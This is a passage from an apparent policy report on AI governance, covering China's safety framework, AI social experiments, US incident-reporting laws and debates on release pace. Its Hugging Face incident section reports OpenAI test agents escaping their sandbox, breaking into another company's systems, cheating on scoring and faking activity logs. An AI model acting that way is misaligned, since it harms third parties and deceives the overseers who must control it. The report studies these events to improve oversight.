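The DSA has the longer record of enforcement, and the most relevant case concerns the shopping platform Temu. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the systemic risks from illegal products, which shows that it will fine a company for a poor risk assessment alone. The decision came two years after Temu's designation. The Commission took five months to open proceedings and another nine to issue preliminary findings. At the same pace, a first decision on ChatGPT would come in August 2028 and would probably concern models that OpenAI had replaced long before.

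## China's risk framework and social experiments

The Chinese state helps track social effects of AI that no single company's risk assessment can capture. It publishes a yearly list of AI risks that includes effects on work, education and the social order. It also runs AI social experiments, in which it introduces AI in chosen places and has researchers observe what changes.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

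The list of risks is part of China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published it with the national computer emergency response centre. Both come under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator responsible for the rules on human-like chatbots. Researchers, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, also contributed, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

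The framework is guidance, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it. But regulators can measure companies against it, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said of its successor in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Framework 2.0 sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in a model or its data, and application risks come from the way people use it. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment when many people use AI. The 2024 version touched on some of these effects, but the new one gives them their own category, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.

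The framework says that the value of labour is falling, "resulting in a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Economists still disagree about whether this is happening. The framework also warns that reliance on AI could erode people's ability to learn, do research and create independently, and that products imitating human interaction could make users emotionally dependent and so shape their behaviour.

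The last of these concerns is that AI is challenging the traditional social order by upending conventional views on "employment, childbirth, and education", a warning quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Unlike losing a job or the ability to write an essay, changing one's mind about having children hurts the person concerned only if one judges by the traditional order.

Still, the list is broader than the EU's. It includes jobs and emotional dependence, neither of which fits easily into the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Items on the list can also become law quickly. The regulator issued binding rules on emotional dependence seven months later.

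### Grading the risks

The drafters proposed grading each risk on a five-level scale, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

This avoids a gap in European law, where the AI Act's rules depend mainly on a model's abilities and the Digital Services Act's on the size of a service's audience. A chatbot of ordinary ability that flatters hundreds of millions of people could get a high grade in China for its scale alone. The grade could also rise without any change to the model if an app grew from 50,000 users to 50 million.

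Much depends on how regulators combine the three factors, and Framework 2.0 left that decision largely to those responsible for each sector. Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

### Countermeasures and standards

The framework also contains more than 30 recommendations for different stages of a system's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Operators should keep logs and watermark their systems' output, and users should get advice on overuse. For extreme situations, the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

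Such measures suit a fault in one system much better than a slow social effect, such as falling demand for junior staff. The imbalance persists in the newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the Chinese text, technical measures against derivative risks take up about one page, while an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents takes up nine.

The framework is put into practice mainly through standards. Four months after the 2024 version, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by the following autumn. In January 2026 the committee published a draft guide to the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. Its drafters included Huawei, Xiaomi, Alibaba's cloud company and two of China's largest banks. These firms know what is technically feasible, but they also benefit from standards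 they can easily meet.

### The 2026 version

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Most of the new material concerns agents and robots, whose mistakes can do damage in the physical world. Wen described releasing three versions in three years as governing in small, quick steps.

According to Jiang, the preface to Framework 2.0 called the previous year's breakthroughs "beyond expectation". Framework 3.0 states in its preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of the technology will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. It adds that AI has moved quickly from a few professional uses to the general public. The prefaces therefore express more concern about AI's growing abilities and fast adoption than about how often companies release models.

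In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators, with tests that change as the technology does. Outside checks would address a weakness of the EU's code, under which the developer usually decides whether an update matters. But someone first has to develop the tests Wang called for, and all three concern technical faults.

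### How an AI social experiment works

Tests of an AI model cannot show how it will affect a school or neighbourhood that adopts it. Since 2019, researchers at Tsinghua University, notably the public policy scholar Su Jun, have promoted AI social experiments to study these effects. The government has since approved 92 national experimental bases, where local authorities, universities and companies try out AI in fields such as education, health and care for older people.

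One base, in Dalian, has worked on "smart community governance" since August 2021. Dalian University of Technology runs it with the city's Civil Affairs Bureau, and eight ministries and commissions approved it, according to the university's *Key Laboratories*.

In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the national market regulator released guidelines for these social experiments, *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025). Each experiment needs an organisation that will use the technology, a research team and a technology supplier. They choose a typical use of AI, agree on a plan and carry out any necessary ethics review. The researchers then decide how to measure the effects they are studying, select people or places to receive the technology, and set up a control group that does not receive it. They collect data through observation, questionnaires and digital records, then pass the results to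 the parties concerned, ideally as a proposed standard or policy.

The guidelines describe effects at three levels.

| Level | Possible effects | Suggested measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Changes in mood, habits, values and relationships, such as gaming addiction | How often people use a product; surveys of happiness, security and perceived risk |
| Organisational | Changes in workflows and in who does what | Sales, productivity, quality and speed of response |
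| Societal | Changes in government, public services, public opinion and participation | Speed of government response, economic growth, energy savings, satisfaction with services |

The individual level comes closest to studying unintended harm. At the societal level, the suggested measurements mainly show whether AI makes government and the economy work better. A city could do well on all of them while its young people struggled to find a first job. Elsewhere, the guidelines mention structural unemployment and young people's internet addiction as problems for future standards to address.

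Lyu's *Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance* distinguishes between using AI to govern society, which Lyu calls the current model of "intelligent social governance", and governing a society that AI has changed, which Lyu calls the future model. A base that installs AI to run a neighbourhood more efficiently is following the current model, while finding out whether neighbours now talk to one another less belongs to the future one.

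### An example from a school

Education has been one of the main fields for these experiments, and Beijing Normal University's *Smart Education Newsletter* devoted its June 2022 issue to them. A good experiment could test for the loss of independent learning that worried TC260's drafters. In a hypothetical example, a city gives an AI writing tutor to pupils in 20 schools but not to those in 20 similar schools. Pupils in both groups write an essay at the start of the year and another at the end.

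| Average essay mark | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with the tutor, pupils may use it | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Schools with the tutor, pupils write unaided | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Control schools, pupils write unaided | 60 | 66 | +6 |

The control schools show that pupils would probably have gained six points without the tutor. Pupils who used it gained only three points when tested without it, so the tutor left their independent skill three points lower than it would otherwise have been. Without the control schools, a head teacher could mistake the three-point gain for progress, and one who looked only at essays written with the tutor would report a great success. With this comparison, the city could withdraw or redesign the tutor before other cities bought it.

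The number of schools matters as much as the number of pupils. If one school had the tutor and another did not, a new head teacher or an outbreak of flu could explain a difference in their results, even with a thousand pupils in each. Any base that covers a single district has the same problem. Its researchers can observe what changes there, but they need several comparable districts to tell whether AI caused it.

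Frequent updates make the result harder to interpret. If the supplier updated the tutor every six weeks, pupils would use about seven versions in a 40-week school year, and the three-point loss would be an average across all of them. By the time the researchers published the result, the city would be deciding whether to buy an eighth version. Keeping one version unchanged in half of the 20 schools would show whether the updates mattered, though those pupils might miss improvements. The finding would still be useful if any tutor that writes fluently caused the harm, since later versions would also write fluently.

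A consumer chatbot is even harder to study in this way. The guidelines' examples are mostly older technologies, such as face recognition, driverless cars and recommendation algorithms, which a city can install in one place and not another. Doubao reached hundreds of millions of people, and nobody assigned them to groups. Pupils in the control schools could use it at home, so the trial would measure only what the school's tutor added. To observe a new chatbot before it spread nationally, the government would have to persuade companies to launch it in some areas first.

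Consent is also difficult. Under the guidelines, people should know that they are dealing with AI and be able to opt out easily. This is simple enough for an app, but a resident can hardly opt out of an AI system that handles all of a district's complaints. And if the people who dislike a system leave the trial, the results will look better than they should.

### Reasons to report success

The bases have published few negative results. Some experiments may have gone well, but the people running them also have reasons to report success. In Dalian, for instance, the bureau responsible for community services helps run the base that studies those services.

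The guidelines do little to counter this. They call for each experiment to be evaluated on how well the partners built the site, carried out the plan, managed risks and used the results. It is easier for partners to show that they used the results when a trial leads to a new standard than when it leads to a recommendation against adoption. The guidelines also do not require researchers to publish their results or to register in advance what they will measure, so a team could measure ten things and report only the three that improved.

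Cities also compete for prestige and investment. Suzhou's government said in its 2021 plan for an AI pilot zone that by 2023 the city would be an internationally influential centre of the AI industry and a model area for "humanistic" social experiments. Officials with such a target would find it awkward to report that an experiment had made people lonelier.

Xu's *Experimentalist Governance* proposes safeguards for AI experiments that include protecting people's rights, sharing information and exempting participants from some liability. The exemption could make failures easier to admit, but residents would still need a way to claim compensation. Publishing every plan before the trial begins would probably do more than the exemption, and would cost very little.

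### Simulated societies

Some researchers try to avoid the delay, and the risk to real people, by experimenting on simulated people. The guidelines call for standards for this method too. A prominent example is AgentSociety, which Piao and colleagues at Tsinghua published in 2025. They used language models to simulate more than 10,000 residents of a virtual city, with needs, emotions and opinions. The simulated residents moved around the city, worked, spent money and talked to one another. The simulation produced about five million interactions.

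In one experiment, simulated people discussed gun control in the United States. Among those who could talk to anyone, 39% moved to a more extreme position, compared with 52% of those who talked only to people they agreed with. Among those who talked only to opponents, 89% became more moderate. In another experiment, the researchers simulated a hurricane and compared the residents' movements with mobile phone data from Hurricane Dorian, which hit the American coast in 2019. Like the real residents, the simulated ones went out much less as the storm arrived and resumed their trips afterwards.

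The hurricane is the better test because the researchers had detailed records to compare with, but almost anyone could have predicted that people stay indoors during a hurricane. The gun control results match a popular theory about echo chambers, which must have appeared many times in the language model's training data. Real people do not always follow the theory. In an experiment published in 2018 by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, Republicans who spent a month following a Twitter account that shared liberal views became more conservative.

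Such a society is also less varied than its population suggests. Ten thousand residents who run on the same model may share its blind spots, much as Kohli's nine AI judges amounted to about two independent votes. Simulation can take days instead of months, so it suits the pace of releases and could help a regulator decide which effects to look for, but it is much weaker as evidence that an effect will occur. A more demanding test would be to publish a simulation's forecast before a real trial at one of the bases, then compare it with the trial's results.

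### Ethics review, legislation and political priorities

In March 2026 China adopted ethics review measures for AI. They add to general 2023 rules for science and technology, which require organisations doing sensitive research to get an ethics committee's approval. The 2023 rules also require a second review by outside experts for some projects, such as systems that strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

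Review of this kind works best when developers know that they are building something sensitive. A company making an AI companion could hardly deny that its product affects emotions, but the team behind a general assistant might not think of its next update that way. Committees also usually sit inside the organisations whose work they review, so a member who wants to delay a popular product may come under pressure from colleagues.

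According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, China has so far added AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law. Chinese legal scholars have published their own drafts of a comprehensive AI law. Such a law could make parts of the framework binding, including its risk grades, and could require companies to cooperate with social experiments. That cooperation would give researchers access to products that the bases cannot install or withhold themselves.

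Political control will probably limit what such experiments can reveal. Sheehan and Singer think China's binding AI rules so far are mainly meant to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs. In 2023, for example, TC260 published standards for a "clean" set of training data with all sensitive political content removed, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024).

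The same priority could affect research on social harm when the findings might threaten people in power, which a study of pupils' essays would not. If AI left many graduates out of work, a careful researcher would also want to ask whether they had become angrier or trusted the government less. The answers would be among the most useful early signs of a systemic risk, but a local base would have good reason not to share them.

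## Incident reports and measures of social harm

A social experiment can study only a product chosen in advance. For everything else, governments depend on people to notice and report problems. Aviation has relied on such reports for decades, and American states have begun to require similar ones from AI companies.

An incident reporting system needs to define which events count. Somebody must have a duty to report those events, because companies rarely gain from publicising their own failures. The reports have to reach a body with enough staff to read them, and someone must investigate the serious ones, since the first account of an accident is usually incomplete. That body has to publish enough detail for other companies to avoid the same mistake.

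### The duties in California and New York

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of "frontier" models, which are models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the European Union's threshold.

Developers must report any "critical safety incident". The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

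- Someone steals or tampers with a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

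California's law and a similar one in Illinois use the same definition. The table compares the California and New York duties with a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. New York's deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | California | New York | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Frontier developers; the public may also report | News stories |
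| What counts | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Harm, or plausible future harm, involving any AI system |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anyone who visits the website |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Individual entries |
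| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Running |

The EU's voluntary code sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. New York allows only 72 hours, but the report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Large developers that fail to report face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

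New York's new office, DIGIT, can also create further transparency requirements by regulation, without waiting for the legislature each time the technology changes (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The office is still very small. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

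Almost nothing in the earlier cases would meet the two states' definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users reached hundreds of millions of people, but neither law would have required the company to report it.

### How the OECD's monitor classifies a story

The OECD's monitor covers much more because it doesn't need companies to cooperate. Software gathers news stories and labels each one an "incident" if an AI system has led to harm, or a "hazard" if it plausibly could. It classes the rest as "complementary information" or as unrelated.

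In one OECD entry, *Experts Warn of AI Systems Evolving Beyond Human Understanding*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warn that AI is becoming too complex for people to understand, especially as it begins to improve itself. The monitor labelled the story a hazard. According to an AI-generated explanation, this was because the article was about AI systems, described credible risks to human autonomy and democracy, and reported no harm so far. The entry lists the "general public" as the group affected.

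Each step is reasonable, but the result is easy to misuse. Anyone who counts hazards will count this warning alongside a real near miss, such as a hospital system that almost gave a patient the wrong drug. If ten more scientists issued similar warnings next month, the total could rise even though the danger hadn't changed. The software also classified the risks as credible based only on the article. The OECD cautions that entries do not represent its official views.

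Even if every recorded incident is real, the count can rise while the rate per user falls. Suppose the monitor recorded 100 chatbot incidents one year and 150 the next, while the number of users doubled. The count would have risen by half, but the rate per user would have fallen by a quarter. If journalists had also reported a larger share of incidents in the second year, the true rate would have fallen further. The monitor is therefore more useful for finding cases to investigate than for judging whether harm is becoming more common.

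### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards and given the agents very difficult hacking exercises, and the agents went looking for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack another company. The dates below are from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

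| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that agents caused. Those in charge do not know about the message board, and testing later resumes |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, unnoticed by OpenAI |
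| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

The victim therefore found the attack before the company responsible did, and nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs at OpenAI and the alert. A short legal deadline would not have helped much. If New York's law had been in force and had covered the attack, a 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen two days after OpenAI told the public. If the 72 hours had started with the late-May observations, the state would have been notified about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But those observations fit the legal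 definition even less well than the attack did, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed.

A California state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack itself "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had found it less clear whether the law required one. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this kind of test as excluded.

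That leaves the questions of whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The question about catastrophe remains hard, which exposes a flaw in the definition. A company has to establish how dangerous an event was before it must report it, although reports are meant to help the state find that out.

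Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or reveal a failure of safety measures. The late-May observations would probably have met the last criterion. OpenAI itself has since asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What the investigation added

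OpenAI's first announcement left even specialists with questions. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported these in late July, including how the model had justified its behaviour to itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) said the answers came in a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page report from outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

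Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and some 700 joined the attack. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Some agents refused to take part, while others dropped their objections after reading their peers' messages, much as agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheating.

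OpenAI's own analysis included findings that a "short and plain statement" to a state office would have left out. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. This suggests a practical remedy, teaching models to stop and say when a task seems impossible. OpenAI also found that a monitoring system it now uses would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

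The outside inquiry had serious limits, however. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the early signs in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore knows a good deal about why the agents misbehaved but much less about why OpenAI was slow to notice. A public investigator with legal powers could have investigated both.

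METR wants companies to systematically log such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents defied their developers' or users' intentions.

More cases came to light once people started looking. In July, KQED could find only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had disclosed a model escaping its test environment, and warned that the lack of disclosures from other developers did not show that their models had stayed contained. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that by the end of September Meta and Google had each acknowledged similar cases, in which a model undergoing security testing broke into another organisation's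 systems. Australia disclosed that in June one of OpenAI's agents had got into the government's Medicare portal, and Reuters connected the company's agents with the hijacking of a German website a month earlier. Both incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so reporting them earlier might have warned other companies.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting proposals include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). None of these recommendations was law in early December.

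### Open models and everyday agents

A wider definition would still leave out most organisations that use AI. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law misses many of the coming risks because its coverage depends on how much computing power went into a model. They would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. A less capable model that can make payments for a hospital might then matter more than a highly capable one that only answers questions.

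Open models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap. A company can see what a model does when it runs on the company's own servers, but once someone downloads a copy, the developer usually learns nothing more about it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone along the supply chain, including the firms that build agents and those that deploy them. Torreggiani and colleagues note that in October 2026 an open-source tool for testing security leaked details that South Korean financial firms held on over 65,000 people. In such a case, the firms or the tool's operator would know what had happened long before any model developer did.

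They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators. The faked logs in the OpenAI case support this warning, so investigators probably need records that the agents cannot alter. There is no agreed standard for what an AI incident report should contain, so reports from different companies may be impossible to compare.

Their argument about coverage is strong, but a rule requiring everyone who runs an open model to report incidents would be almost impossible to enforce, because many are individuals and some live abroad. A more realistic start would be to require reports from organisations that already answer to a regulator, such as banks and hospitals, and to make voluntary reporting easy for the rest. Both states go a small way towards this by letting members of the public report, although in New York DIGIT must review only the developers' reports and may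 ignore the public's.

### Harm without an incident

Even a perfect reporting system would miss some harms because they never occur as a distinct event. If an employer hires 81 trainees instead of 100 because of AI, there is no incident to report, and none of the 19 people it did not hire can know that AI was the reason. A pupil who gradually loses the ability to plan an essay, or someone who sees friends a little less often each month, also has nothing to report on any particular day.

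Noticing such changes requires measuring the same thing repeatedly, starting before the change. Researchers found the 19% shortfall in young people's employment this way, using payroll records, and did not need any AI company's cooperation. To track skills, a school system could have each year's 15-year-olds write a similar essay without AI and see whether the marks change over time.

### Why research arrives late

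Ordinary research is often too slow to establish whether a product that keeps changing causes harm. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, a 2025 paper in *Science* by the psychologist Amy Orben and Matias, argues that companies constantly alter their products and leave much of the safety research to outside scientists, who have far less money and limited access to data. Policymakers wait for firm evidence of harm before they act. By the time it arrives, the product has changed, and the company can say that the findings no longer apply.

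OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. At that rate, the model would change about ten times during a two-year study. If analysis and publication took another year, readers would be deciding what to do about a product that had changed about fifteen times since the study began.

The study could also miss a harmful version. Suppose one of the ten versions in use during the study cut the time people spent with friends by 10%, and the others had no effect. If each version was used for the same length of time, the average effect over the two years would be 1%, too small for most studies to detect.

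Orben and Matias proposed public registries where people could report harms, so that researchers would know sooner what to investigate. They also wanted scientists to test possible remedies while still studying the causes. For example, a regulator could have companies remind some chatbot users how long they had been talking after one hour, and others after two. It would learn which timing worked better without first having to determine how much harm long conversations do. Finally, they argued that governments should act on less evidence instead of waiting for conclusive proof.

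That last proposal carries the most risk. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a government that acts too early may entrench a policy that does not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Weak evidence seems good enough for a step that is easy to take and reverse, such as a reminder, but it is a poor basis for closing a service that people depend on, as Chinese users found in July.

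Old research can remain useful after a new version is released. A harm that comes from features all the versions share will probably persist, as with the school writing tutor. Researchers can therefore study the features instead of the product, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking chatbots.

### Faster ways to measure

A standing panel is a large group of people who agree to answer the same questions every few weeks for years. Because researchers have already recruited the panel, they can survey it the day after a release and compare the results with those from the week before. Frequent updates then become useful, because each one gives researchers another chance to see whether people's answers change.

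Panels measure common experiences much better than rare ones. If 20% of a panel of 10,000 said they would rather confide in a chatbot than in a friend, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points. But OpenAI estimated that only 0.15% of users were unusually attached, so the same panel would include about 15 of them, and a rise to 20 could easily be chance. An update also usually reaches everyone at about the same time, so a change in the answers might be due to Christmas or an election rather than the update. Companies could help by leaving a small random group on the old version for a few weeks.

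Usage monitoring draws on logs that cover all of a company's users, so it can reveal rare problems within days, along with changes such as longer conversations at night. It cannot show offline changes, such as whether someone has stopped calling a sister, and the company decides what to look for. Outside researchers with access to the data could investigate their own questions. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request such data, but the California and New York laws do not.

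Combining surveys with chat histories would probably work best. Panel members could volunteer to share their histories, including dates and model versions, with independent researchers. The researchers could then match the changes people reported in their lives to what they had been using at the time. Volunteers may be less troubled than people who refuse, however, so researchers would need to check the results against company data.

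In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. A common standard would make companies' figures comparable, whereas their figures on sycophancy currently are not. Independent checks would make it harder for a company to choose the measure that makes it look best.

But once a company knows the measure, it can train its models to score well on it without making them safer, so the verifiers would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. Measuring harms that many companies cause together, such as a shortage of entry-level jobs, would still require national statistics.

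### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

Companies can reasonably object that writing reports takes time, especially during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a simple notice is enough at first, with a full account after the company has dealt with the problem. Less urgent matters could go into a periodic report. Both states already require something similar. Every three months, large developers must normally send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains the requirement for California.

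The rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems if those that don't look have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies a reason to keep quiet. One way to encourage reporting is to protect the people who do it, as American aviation does. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally does not punish people who promptly report an unintentional error.

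Incident reports can contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that nobody has repaired yet, so both states exempt them from public-records laws (the California text is on CounselStack). State offices may still pass the reports to other authorities. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

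Too much secrecy would keep outsiders from learning from the reports, though. Outside experts, including employees of rival companies, raised many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack, and they could do so only because it was public. An anonymous yearly summary is a weak substitute, and it may not be very anonymous, since so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one was involved. Publishing a fuller account once the weakness is repaired would better serve both security and outside scrutiny.

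Over-reporting is a real risk, as curl's volunteers have experienced. Suppose a wider definition brought in 600 reports a year. If each took a day to assess and 30 of them needed a 20-day investigation, the work would take 1,200 days a year, or between five and six full-time staff. That is far more staff than DIGIT had in September, but it would still be a small agency. New York's law already requires large developers to share the office's running costs.

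## Whether AI releases should be slowed

Companies keep releasing new models while researchers are still gathering evidence about the old ones. Some people conclude that releases should wait for that evidence. Others think that society would learn less if releases were delayed, or that the growth of AI's abilities or its adoption matters more and might not slow with the releases.

### The case for releasing often

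OpenAI has long argued that releasing models early is a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company favors a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. It argues that a gradual transition, unlike a sudden one, would let people and institutions experience each system's benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low.

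OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains when developers can learn to make AI safer by releasing it. If AGI arrived in one leap, they could only practice for that moment, and it would make sense to treat today's weaker systems with great caution. OpenAI says it reasoned this way in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes it can make the next one safe by learning from the current one.

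The argument for small releases holds only if lessons from one model apply to the next and are learned before the next is released. This worked reasonably well for sycophancy, since OpenAI responded to the failure of April 2025 by developing a test and a training signal that it used for GPT-5. Small releases also make it easier to trace a problem to its cause, because each one combines fewer changes.

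Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects to the burden of proof in the company's newer statement, which he thinks tips it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also disputes the history, arguing that the caution of 2019 was an example of iterative deployment and not an alternative to it, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it had learned at each one (Wccftech, *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*).

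The objection is serious for social effects that develop slowly. Evidence that a chatbot makes people dependent is unlikely ever to be incontrovertible, and the danger is not immediate. A company that waited for incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger would therefore never delay a release over such effects.

OpenAI could argue against slowing releases because some faults appear only in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on a single task for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, so the company paused access. It then built new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But the episode supports small trials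 much better than releases to hundreds of millions of people, because only a small group inside the company had used the model.

A better defence of frequent releases is that delaying them does not slow development. METR found in 2026 that Anthropic's internal models had improved faster than people would have inferred from its public ones. If a rule delayed only public releases, companies could keep improving their models in private, and the public would get the improvements in larger jumps.

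### The case that adoption is slow anyway

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this debate concerns the wrong speed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products and deciding to adopt them, each of which has its own speed limit. They expect the large effects on the economy and society to take decades, as electricity's did, because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology makes much difference.

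Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty about AI's effects and on resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. On this view, paying more people to maintain open-source software would improve security more than delaying a model that finds software flaws.

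The argument depends on institutions controlling the pace of adoption. Hospitals do control it, but a lonely person can talk to a chatbot without a committee's approval. OpenAI's weekly audience grew twelvefold in under three years. Adoption also affects people who don't use the tools themselves. The volunteers who maintain curl had not adopted any, but were swamped by AI-assisted reports from strangers who had.

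Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates adoption. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they point out that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The evidence on jobs mostly fits their account, since young people's employment seems to depend more on how quickly firms adopt AI than on how often companies release models. Their account seems right about firms but is much less convincing about private life.

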